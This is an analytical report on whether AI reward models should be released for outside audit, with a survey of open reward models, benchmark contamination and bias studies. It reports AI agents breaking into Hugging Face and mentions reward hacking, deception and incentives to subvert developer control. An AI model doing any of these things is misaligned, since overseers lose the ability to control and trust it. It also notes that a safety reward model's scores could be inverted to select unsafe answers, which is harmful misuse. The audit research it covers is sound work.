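A commenter on elandgre's post worried that people would write dishonest texts to suit a public reward model, much as website owners write pages to suit a search engine. Someone replied by proposing two reward models, a public one for training and a hidden one for testing.

Two reward models would help only if they made different mistakes. If both learned from the same labels, they would often overrate the same texts. Outsiders also could not inspect the hidden model, so the problem of trust would return. The danger also depends on how a company uses the public model. During RLHF, a reward model scores only the policy's own answers, so a dishonest web page matters only if the policy repeats it. A company that used the same scores to rank web pages or select training data would be much more exposed. Keeping a reward model secret does not protect it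 from the policy, which can learn to exploit it from its scores alone.

In the same discussion, the commenter worried that less skilled developers might over-optimize by training too long against a released reward model, produce bad chatbots and cause a backlash. The commenter therefore preferred to release finished chat models. Gao and colleagues' experiments support part of this concern, but they also suggest that a small developer might do more damage with its own reward model if that model was small and trained on little data. The company could reduce the risk by publishing the training settings it used and the point at which human judges stopped seeing improvement. Releasing the chat model as well, which elandgre accepted as a reasonable alternative, would help auditors trace faults from one model to the other.

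The post's main reply to the misuse objection is that a language model gets most of its abilities from its initial training on large amounts of text. Releasing a reward model should therefore add little to what a malicious user could do, and worries about disinformation are better arguments against releasing powerful language models. This reply works for access through an API, but it is weaker for the release of weights that contain most of a powerful language model.

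A reward model for safety can also be misused in a way the post does not discuss. Anyone could reverse its scores to select the least safe answer. They would still need a language model that can and will produce dangerous answers, so the added harm depends on which language models are already public.

### If training relies less on learned scores

The case for release dates from a time when the standard tool was a separate reward model that returned a single score. In early 2024, Lambert was already predicting that most developers would adopt DPO, and that generative reward models would eventually match or outperform those that return only a score.

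Several of the recent studies use these alternatives or, for mathematics and programming, check answers with a program. But Nvidia still used learned reward models for RLHF in 2025. These studies don't show how much of a commercial chatbot's training depends on each method.

Releasing a scalar reward model is less useful if such models play a smaller role, but outsiders still have reason to examine whatever assigns the reward. A program can check a sum, but it cannot decide how to comfort someone or discuss a political dispute. Such answers still need human or learned judgement, and they are where people are most likely to disagree about values. Automatic checks can also be faulty, as the programming tests in *Checking the Checkers* were.

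The kind of access would have to change with the method:

- For a generative reward model, outsiders would need its instructions as well as the model. They could still use paired texts, but each test would take longer, and they might have to repeat it because the verdict can vary.
- For DPO, they would need both the trained policy and its starting point to calculate the implied reward. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick say that removing the separate reward model makes the encoding of values more opaque, although it may also leave fewer steps at which errors can enter.
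- For an automatic check, they would need its code and a sample of the answers that it accepted.

### Weights, data, an API or appointed auditors

| Form of access | What outsiders could do | What they could not see | Main risk for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Score any text, study the model's internals and train policies with it | Whether a fault came from the labels | Competitors use the reward model and may recover the language model inside it |
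| Weights and training data | Also trace faults to particular labels or groups of annotators | How the company used the scores | Competitors also get the data |
| API | Score texts of their choice | The weights, the data and any unannounced change of version | Competitors copy the reward model by collecting its scores |
| Appointed auditors | Examine the reward model alongside private training records, if the agreement allows it | Anything outside the agreement, while the public sees only the published findings | Confidential information leaks |

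Releasing a reward model's weights together with its data would help answer most of the questions Lambert, Gilbert and Zick want to investigate. They ask who supplied the preferences, whether paid annotators followed their own values or the instructions, and how much the base model influences the result. To answer the last question, researchers need to train new reward models from different base models on the same data, which they cannot do through an API.

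An API is enough for testing a reward model on paired texts, and limiting its use could make copying the model harder. The four main sections of RewardBench take about 6,000 scores, whereas Gao and colleagues may have needed up to 200,000 to train imitators of their gold reward model. A limit of 10,000 scores per researcher would cover those four sections and about 2,000 more pairs. Competitors could still pool accounts, and exact scores contain more information than simple labels, so the limit would slow copying but not prevent it. The company would also have to keep the same version available long enough for others to repeat a test.

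Appointed auditors could see the most sensitive evidence, but there are few of them and they have little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier outside investigation of OpenAI, held after the company's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026. Three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Thousands of people could examine a public reward model for years, although they would not have the company's private records.

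### Will the new outside evaluators see reward models?

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The companies have since announced their first arrangements, but neither has publicly confirmed that evaluators will be able to examine or run its reward models.

Anthropic allows more outside study. In October it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Reward models are not on this list, so METR may be able to study them. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit,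 is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its description of the access, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. Any of the first three could involve a reward model, but the description doesn't mention one. OpenAI also adjusts the access to each assessment:

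- Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. One of the claims they will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. This seems the most likely assessment to involve reward models, because the reward creates the incentive. The access described for its first stage includes training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions.
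- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample checkpoints and see answers that the model wrote during training.
- Transluce, a research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in the reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests, not of the reward itself.
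- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will monitor training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI could still keep reward models out of these assessments. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research to protect intellectual property. Critics interviewed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say assessors get much less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. For example, no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

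Publication rules matter as much as access. Apollo Research can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An assessor could therefore find a fault in a reward model and report it without the paired texts that would let others check the finding.

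METR's access to training answers could be especially useful if the records include their reward scores. METR could then see which answers scored higher as the policy changed, which an outsider with only the reward model could not. But METR could not use stored scores to test a new pair of texts unless OpenAI also let it run the reward model.

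## Which strong reward models have been released, and whether their scores hold up

Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic can still study the reward models that other developers have released. The number of these models has grown quickly since early 2024, when Lambert counted about ten usable ones. In October 2024, Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared its results with those of more than 140 reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) counted 166 reward models, most with public weights.

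The table lists the main releases, all with public weights. A dash means the developer did not release a chat model trained with the reward model.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Built on | Training data | Chat model trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | June 2024 | 340 billion | Nemotron-4 | HelpSteer2, public | Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct |
| Ai2: Tulu 2.5 reward models | June 2024 | 13 and 70 billion | Llama 2 | Public | Tulu 2.5 PPO models |
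| Skywork: Skywork-Reward | September 2024 | 8 and 27 billion | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | 80,000 pairs, public | – |
| Nvidia: Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | October 2024 | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 | HelpSteer2-Preference, public | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct |
| Alibaba's Qwen team: WorldPM | May 2025 | 72 billion | Qwen2.5 | Pairs from public forums | – |
| Ai2: RewardBench 2 models | June 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | Llama 3.1 | Tulu and Skywork pairs, public | – |
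| Skywork: Skywork-Reward-V2 | July 2025 | 0.6 to 8 billion | Llama 3 and Qwen3 | 26 to 40 million pairs, not released with the models | – |

A reward model's training data and its weights can have different licences. Nvidia released HelpSteer2-Preference under CC BY 4.0, which allows any reuse that credits the source. But a reward model built on Llama or Gemma is still subject to Meta's or Google's terms for the base model.

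OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are missing from the list of developers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. All ten were built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, but neither company developed any of them. Claude and Gemini appear in the RewardBench 2 rankings, but only as chat models that Malik and colleagues prompted to judge answers. None of these lists includes a reward model that any of the four companies used for a deployed product. The lists are incomplete, but researchers would probably have noticed the release of a reward model behind ChatGPT or Claude.

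The strongest open reward models still seem to be from 2025. In June 2026, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model ranked first on RewardBench and RM-Bench, according to Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a web page that collects published results. The 2026 releases include Skylenage's *SkyJM Gen 9B*, a generative reward model that scores answers against a written rubric and comes with a dataset. How it compares with the Skywork models is unclear.

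### Nvidia's reward model and the chat model it trained

Nvidia's October 2024 release is the closest to what Lambert had asked for. Annotators compared answers that already had quality ratings and explained their choices in writing. Nvidia then trained a reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, by combining the Bradley-Terry method with regression, which predicts the ratings directly. The model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest score at the time.

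Nvidia used this reward model and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, to further train Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The resulting chat model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, also the best result at the time, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

Because the reward model and both versions of the chat model are public, an outsider can check whether the reward model's faults carried over to the chat model. For example, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that on RM-Bench the reward model was right 92.2% of the time when the correct answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 47.8% when the wrong answer was. An auditor could check whether Nvidia's chat model writes longer or more heavily formatted answers than Meta's original. If it does, the annotators' written explanations might show whether they preferred that style too.

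Ai2 had also released reward models together with the chat models trained with them, in its Tulu 2.5 series, but the four that RM-Bench tested did little better than chance. Nvidia's reward model was among the best available, but its chat model was a variant of Llama, not the model behind a widely used chatbot. Outsiders therefore still can't run the same check on the products that most people use.

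### How RewardBench lost its value for comparing top models

When RewardBench came out, most of the leading models scored between 60% and 70%, and only one scored above 80%. Within months, the best had passed 90%. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the benchmark already needed a second version.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on several newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench but picked the human-preferred response in only 52.3% of PPE's human preference pairs. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored 84.7 on RewardBench and 63.1% on the same pairs.

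Of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are weak evidence that many separate methods worked.

Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, fell from 95.1 to 76.5. The four-answer format explains only part of the drop, since a model that won 95.1% of independent comparisons would beat all three other answers 86% of the time. Harder questions probably explain much of the remaining gap, although the model may also have been better suited to the first benchmark.

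### The overlap in Skywork's first dataset

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Skywork-Reward* that a small, carefully chosen dataset could produce a top-ranked reward model. They selected 80,000 preference pairs from public sources and trained two models on them. The larger one took first place on RewardBench.

Lambert then found that some of the training prompts overlapped with prompts in the benchmark. Skywork traced the overlap to magpie-ultra-v0.1, one of its public sources, and removed 4,957 pairs, about 6% of the dataset. It retrained both models on the remaining pairs and advised RewardBench users to choose the new versions.

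The overlap may have been accidental. The Magpie method has a chat model generate prompts from almost no input. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts. If so, Llama could have reproduced them when generating the Magpie data, and Skywork would have used them without knowing.

The overlap also seems to have done little to raise Skywork's scores. After Skywork removed the overlapping pairs and retrained, the smaller model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. Retraining can change a score slightly by chance, so the overlap may still have had some effect, but the original scores clearly did not depend on it. Outsiders could find the problem, and Skywork could measure its effect, because everyone could identify the affected pairs.

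### Why Skywork-Reward-V2 looked too good

Skywork's second series, released in July 2025, has eight models. Its flagship, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 73.8 with almost nine times as many parameters.

Skywork attributes the improvement to its data. Fewer than 20 annotators spent about nine months on the project, using search engines and language models to check their choices. Language models then labelled more pairs of responses, guided by similar examples that people had checked. Skywork repeatedly searched for pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. Finally, reward models and language models filtered tens of millions of further pairs without human help.

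This produced 26 million pairs. Skywork also trained its flagship model on about 14 million pairs that the process had rejected, after swapping the better and worse answers in each. It found that adding these pairs raised average benchmark scores. In a sample, people agreed with 92% of the swapped labels, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check these pairs rigorously.

*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) questioned these results because Skywork's flagship had made large gains on benchmarks that normally have little to do with one another. The model also did very well on JudgeBench, a test of difficult factual and reasoning questions, without writing out any reasoning. Skywork had not released the new dataset, so Zhilin Wang could not search it for benchmark questions. Wang was the lead author of Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* and had helped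 develop competing reward models, but anyone with the public weights could repeat the test he designed.

### Removing an irrelevant instruction

JudgeBench includes 154 pairs of answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions. Each prompt ends by asking the model to repeat its chosen letter five times, such as KKKKK. This helps a program find the choice but has nothing to do with the question. Wang removed the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still stated its choice elsewhere, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about the same.

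| Skywork model | Original accuracy | After removal | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M (flagship) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

Every model did worse after the change, but the flagship's drop was more than twice as large as any other model's. It went from well ahead of the V2 model with the same base and no swapped pairs to slightly behind it.

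A drop of about five points does not suggest that a model had seen JudgeBench. Skywork released v0.1 in September 2024, the month before the JudgeBench paper appeared, and its accuracy still fell by 5.5 points. One possible reason for the drop is that these reward models calculate their score at the end of the answer, where the repeated letters make the choice especially clear. The flagship's additional drop still needs an explanation.

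That difference rests on few items. The flagship had a net loss of 21 correct judgements, and the closest V2 model had a net loss of 7. These net figures don't show how many items, if any, changed from wrong to right. If five did for each model, and the two models' changes were independent, the 14-item difference would be about two standard errors. This is reasonable evidence of a real difference, but one test on 154 items is not conclusive.

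Even if the difference is real, there are several possible causes:

- The flagship's training data could include JudgeBench questions, perhaps in reworded form.
- The data could include other questions with the same instruction, so the flagship learned to rely on the repeated letters without having seen the benchmark.
- Skywork could have chosen data that happened to suit the benchmarks. It tracked average benchmark scores while developing its method, so this could happen without any benchmark question entering the training data.

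Wang concludes that the flagship is overfitted to this part of JudgeBench, meaning it relies on features that don't carry over to other questions. He says Skywork may have gamed the benchmark, but that this isn't certain. The result is weaker evidence of overfitting in the other V2 models, whose scores dropped by amounts similar to those of the older models.

### What Skywork has added since

Skywork does not appear to have replied to Wang directly. The current version of its paper does not mention his post, but it addresses two of his criticisms.

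The first was that word matching can miss reworded questions. Skywork originally removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. It later searched both prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five words, and used a language model to discard chance matches. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that this search found no real contamination. It should catch a question whose answer options were reordered, because the question itself would still match. It could miss a thorough paraphrase, and it does not test whether the flagship learned to rely on the repeated letters from other questions.

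Wang also complained that the paper did not show whether the reward models could train a better chat model. Skywork has since used four of its reward models to train two policies with reinforcement learning. The last two columns show each policy's average score on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
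| None (supervised training only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, training with reward models that had higher averages across the seven benchmarks gave better results. Ranking by RewardBench alone would have reversed the middle two reward models. The Llama-based V2 model also trained the best Qwen policy, so the difference in base models did not prevent a large improvement here, although it had in Ai2's PPO experiments.

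This is good evidence that the ordinary V2 models are useful for training, although it comes from their developer and covers only four reward models. It does not meet Wang's test, because Skywork left out the flagship. The paper's new comparison with human judgements also omits the flagship. In that comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B matched human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

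### What outsiders can check without the data

Public weights let others confirm that a developer reported its scores correctly. Malik and colleagues measured Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 84.1 on RewardBench 2, the same score Skywork reported. This result is also harder to dismiss as overfitting, because most of the prompts were new and Ai2 had published the benchmark only a month before Skywork released the model. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, Wang's original figure for the flagship differs from Skywork's by one item.

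Outsiders can also write new tests. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes a way to do this with little labelling. The method searches a large pool of prompts and answers for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. Judging those pairs shows which model is more reliable where they disagree. A developer cannot easily prepare for such a test, because the pairs depend on which models are being compared.

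But researchers can rarely tell from the weights alone why a reward model behaves as it does. Skywork trained models on the same 26 million preference pairs, and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.5 points higher on average than the one built on the newer Qwen3 8B. Wang suspected that some of the contamination came from an interaction between Llama and the preference data. To test this, outsiders would need to examine the pairs or train new models on them.

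Because Skywork's first dataset was public, researchers could find the overlap and also use the pairs in their own experiments. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork's pairs, on Ai2's Tulu pairs and on both. Skywork's data helped most with safety and with recognizing answers that stay on topic, while Ai2's helped more with factual accuracy. Training on both gave the best average score for every base model.

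It is unclear whether outsiders can now do the same with the V2 data. Wang reported in July 2025 that Skywork had no plans to release it. A reader asked on the paper's Hugging Face page whether the dataset would become public, and no answer appears there. PaperNotes' *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a summary of the paper, describes the dataset as publicly available, but the paper announces only the release of the models. Other developers have also kept their data private, including the 2.4 million pairs used to train the InternLM2 reward models.

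Wang argues that current benchmarks reward developers for withholding their training data. Developers that publish their data can lose credibility if others find that it overlaps with the benchmark, so releasing only weights is a less risky way to report a high score. He compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who cannot recognize a bad car will not pay extra for a good one, so honest sellers leave. Careful developers may likewise stop releasing reward models if they cannot compete with inflated scores.

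He suggests that leaderboards mark which models have public data, public weights only, or neither. This would take little work, and developers that disclose enough for others to find a problem would not be the only ones penalized. He also proposes benchmarks with hidden questions, which are harder to game but require outsiders to trust whoever runs them. A third option, training the same chat model with every reward model, would be the most direct test but would require the most computing power.

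## What outside audits of open reward models have found

Wang questioned Skywork's benchmark results using only a reward model's scores. Other researchers have used open reward models to study which features of an answer raise or lower its score. They have found strong preferences that an accuracy figure does not show, but much less evidence that training passes those preferences on to chat models.

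### Scoring a sentence as it grows

In his early test, Lambert scored a sentence as it grew one word at a time and could not explain the jumps. The test produced only 12 scores. The complete list in Interconnects shows that the finished text, "I love to walk the dog, what do you like?", scored 1.30, slightly below the single word "I" at 1.34. The version that breaks off after "what do you" scored highest, at 2.38. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would prefer this fragment to the finished text with a probability of 75%.

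Missing endings don't explain all the jumps, because "I love to walk" is a complete sentence and scored lowest. But one sentence and one reward model cannot show how common such behaviour is.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, symbols or pieces of code. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as the answer to a prompt. That meant about 128,000 answers for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2.

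They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" These are some of the results for two models from the same developer:

| Reward model | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22) | Slurs, words for rape and murder, "Hitler" (−9.56), "ransomware" (−9.38) |
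| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "imagination" (2.84) | The code fragment ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists" (−11.06) |

Christian and colleagues suggest that the lowest scores from a Gemma-based reward model reflect training against harmful answers, while those from a Llama-based one reflect training for helpful answers. That explanation is doubtful, because the same group's later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, notes that both models were trained on the same preference data.

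The ten models also ranked familiar concepts differently from people and from one another. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million comparisons from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things from Wikipedia they rank higher. They had the reward models score more than 7,000 of the same items as answers to a similar "greatest ever" prompt. The Kendall correlation averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, these figures correspond to agreement on about 65% and 78% of pairs. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for another, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM.

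The 65% is not a fair measure of accuracy, because EloEverything's visitors also see pictures and are not a representative sample. The disagreement among the reward models is more informative, because they all received the same prompt. Two models that a developer is choosing between could have similar RewardBench scores but quite different preferences.

### Wording, common words and identity groups

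Christian and colleagues repeated the token search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". Many tokens scored low on both prompts, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. If the reward models treated "worst" as the opposite of "best", one ranking would have been the reverse of the other.

The wording also affected how finely the models distinguished between answers. Christian and colleagues used lists of words that experts had rated from very negative to very positive. With "best", nine of the ten models separated positive words more sharply than negative ones. With "worst", five models separated negative words more sharply. Annotators normally pick the better of two answers, and the researchers suggest that this may leave reward models less able to tell a bad answer from a terrible one. They did not test this by training a reward model on choices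 of the worse answer.

Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are also more common in English, and after adjustment for this, the relationship was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence for this bias is therefore good for "worst" and weak for "best". Christian and colleagues think the bias may come from the base model and may help explain why chatbots often sound generic.

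The most troubling low scores went to the names of minority groups. A low score alone is weak evidence, since most nouns are poor answers to the prompt. GRM-Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave "blacks" the same score as "pathologist". The comparison with EloEverything is stronger evidence, because its visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

Christian and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain the low scores for names of minority groups. These names often appear in answers that annotators reject as offensive, so a reward model may learn to mark down the names themselves. When the researchers searched for longer answers with extreme scores, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring text for both "greatest" and "worst", which fits this explanation. A reward model that had learned hostility to the group would have scored the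 word high as an answer to "worst". A chat model trained on such scores might avoid mentioning these groups, even when a user needs information about them. Comparing scores for answers that differ only in the group named would measure the bias more cleanly.

The search for longer answers also showed that formatting can raise scores. The method repeatedly swaps tokens, using gradients to estimate how each swap would affect the score. For the original "greatest" prompt, GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave "LIFE" a score of 9.45 when the word had two asterisks, a mark for bold type, before it and a full stop after it. That score is almost five points above the best single token's.

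### Tracing values back to the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examines why one reward model put "love" first and the other "freedom". It uses a distinction from psychology between agency, which is pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which is forming and keeping relationships ("love", "friends"). The researchers used the same ten reward models to score 263 words from an established list, with 54 prompts, half asking for something good and half for something bad.

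With the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed with the negative prompts, which would not happen if the models simply favoured certain words whatever the prompt asked. The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages lay about 0.4 standard deviations apart. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. Those for a Llama-based model also included more communion words than agency words, averaging 3.67 and 2.33 respectively.

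A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both the positive and the negative prompts, so the rankings seem to reflect the words themselves more than the values they describe.

To find the source, the researchers looked at the language models on which the reward models were built. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words a relatively high probability as answers, and Gemma 2 2B did the same for communion words. The difference already existed in the pretrained versions, before they were trained to follow instructions.

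They also searched for the largest differences between the two models without choosing words in advance. The formula behind DPO allows the log ratio of two policies' probabilities to serve as a reward. But a token that neither model would ever write can have an enormous ratio, so the researchers weighted the ratio by the token's average probability:

score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. In an invented example, a word with a probability of 1% under Gemma and 5% under Llama scores 0.03 × 1.61 = 0.048. A code fragment that goes from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a much larger log ratio, 9.2, but its score is only about 0.00000005.

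"Freedom" had the highest score of the roughly 85,000 tokens in both vocabularies, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers then compared Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The researchers also trained their own reward models on both base models, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. Bringing them close together took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset, and that data did not close the gap between a Qwen-based reward model and the other two. The two GRM models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developer had used a training method that preserves the base model's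 ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

This experiment changed only the base model, so it is better evidence of causation than the comparisons of public reward models. It also complicates Malik and colleagues' advice to build a reward model from the policy's own base model for PPO. Under a KL penalty, a preference in a shared base model can count twice, once through the starting policy and once through the reward model. If the starting policy writes "freedom" twice as often as "love", and the reward model scores "freedom" 0.1 points higher, the optimal policy with β at 0.1 writes "freedom" 5.4 times as often as "love".

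### Testing whole answers by editing them

Chatbots write paragraphs, so auditors also need to know what affects the score of a longer answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it again. Both versions were therefore the model's rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork dataset, scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people voted on each pair.

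The reward models disagreed with the majority vote in 39.4% of cases, an accuracy of about 61%. They were wrong more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, often favouring answers that used technical terms unnecessarily or made broad claims without details.

The reward models' strong preference for lists was not a fault, because people shared it. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed only about 15% of the time. For flattery, comparing only the overall rates would have missed a larger disagreement. The models chose the flattering answer no more often than people did, but they disagreed with the vote on about 41% of the pairs because they accepted flattery in different cases.

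The training data may be part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 Skywork pairs and found that when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers think reward models turn slight preferences like these into much stronger ones.

This method can find only the biases that researchers think of testing. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose the features itself. Each proposal goes through a test:

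1. The reward model scores two answers to the same prompt.
2. The explainer proposes a behaviour that could account for the difference, such as breaking a solution into steps.
3. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores the edited answers. The proposal passes if the first score rises and the second falls.

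He and colleagues used DPO to train the explainer to prefer proposals that had passed. They then evaluated it on 300 new pairs for each reward model, with three proposals per pair. The table shows how many proposals passed in both directions.

| Reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o's proposals | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
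| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

Even the best explainer was wrong more often than right. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a worthless proposal would pass in both directions a quarter of the time by chance, so some of the proposals that passed are probably wrong too. A plausible explanation of why a reward model prefers an answer is therefore poor evidence until someone tests it by editing the answer and scoring it again.

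From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases:

- padding an answer without adding information
- using more formal or polished language
- repeating details from the user's prompt
- adding neighbouring topics that the user did not ask about
- sounding more definite
- adding precise ranges of uncertainty

In the example of polished language, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", with no change in content. The last two biases have opposite effects. A range of uncertainty can improve an answer if the numbers are sound. With only 50 pairs, it is hard to know how general any of the six biases is.

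Both groups also tried to correct the biases they had found by adding a bias to answers that were already worse and training the reward model to keep ranking those answers lower. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed these effects.

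He and colleagues included a useful control, a reward model trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. For RM-Mistral-7B, the results on two tests of resistance to bias were:

| Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| Ordinary preference data | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| Data aimed at the six biases | 78.7 | 74.5 |

On RewardHackBench, most of the gain came from having more data of any kind. On JudgeBiasBench, most of it came from the targeted examples.

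### Changing the wording but not the content

A reward model should rank two answers the same way after someone fixes a typo or rephrases a sentence. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models by applying 28 kinds of change to RewardBench's prompts and answers, including paraphrases, spelling mistakes and extra quotation marks. Accuracy fell across all model types and sizes, sometimes to below 50%. Seven of the ten models return a score, and the most accurate of these lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

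The clearest case is mathematics in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final result in a box and every wrong solution puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the very high scores had come from recognizing the format.

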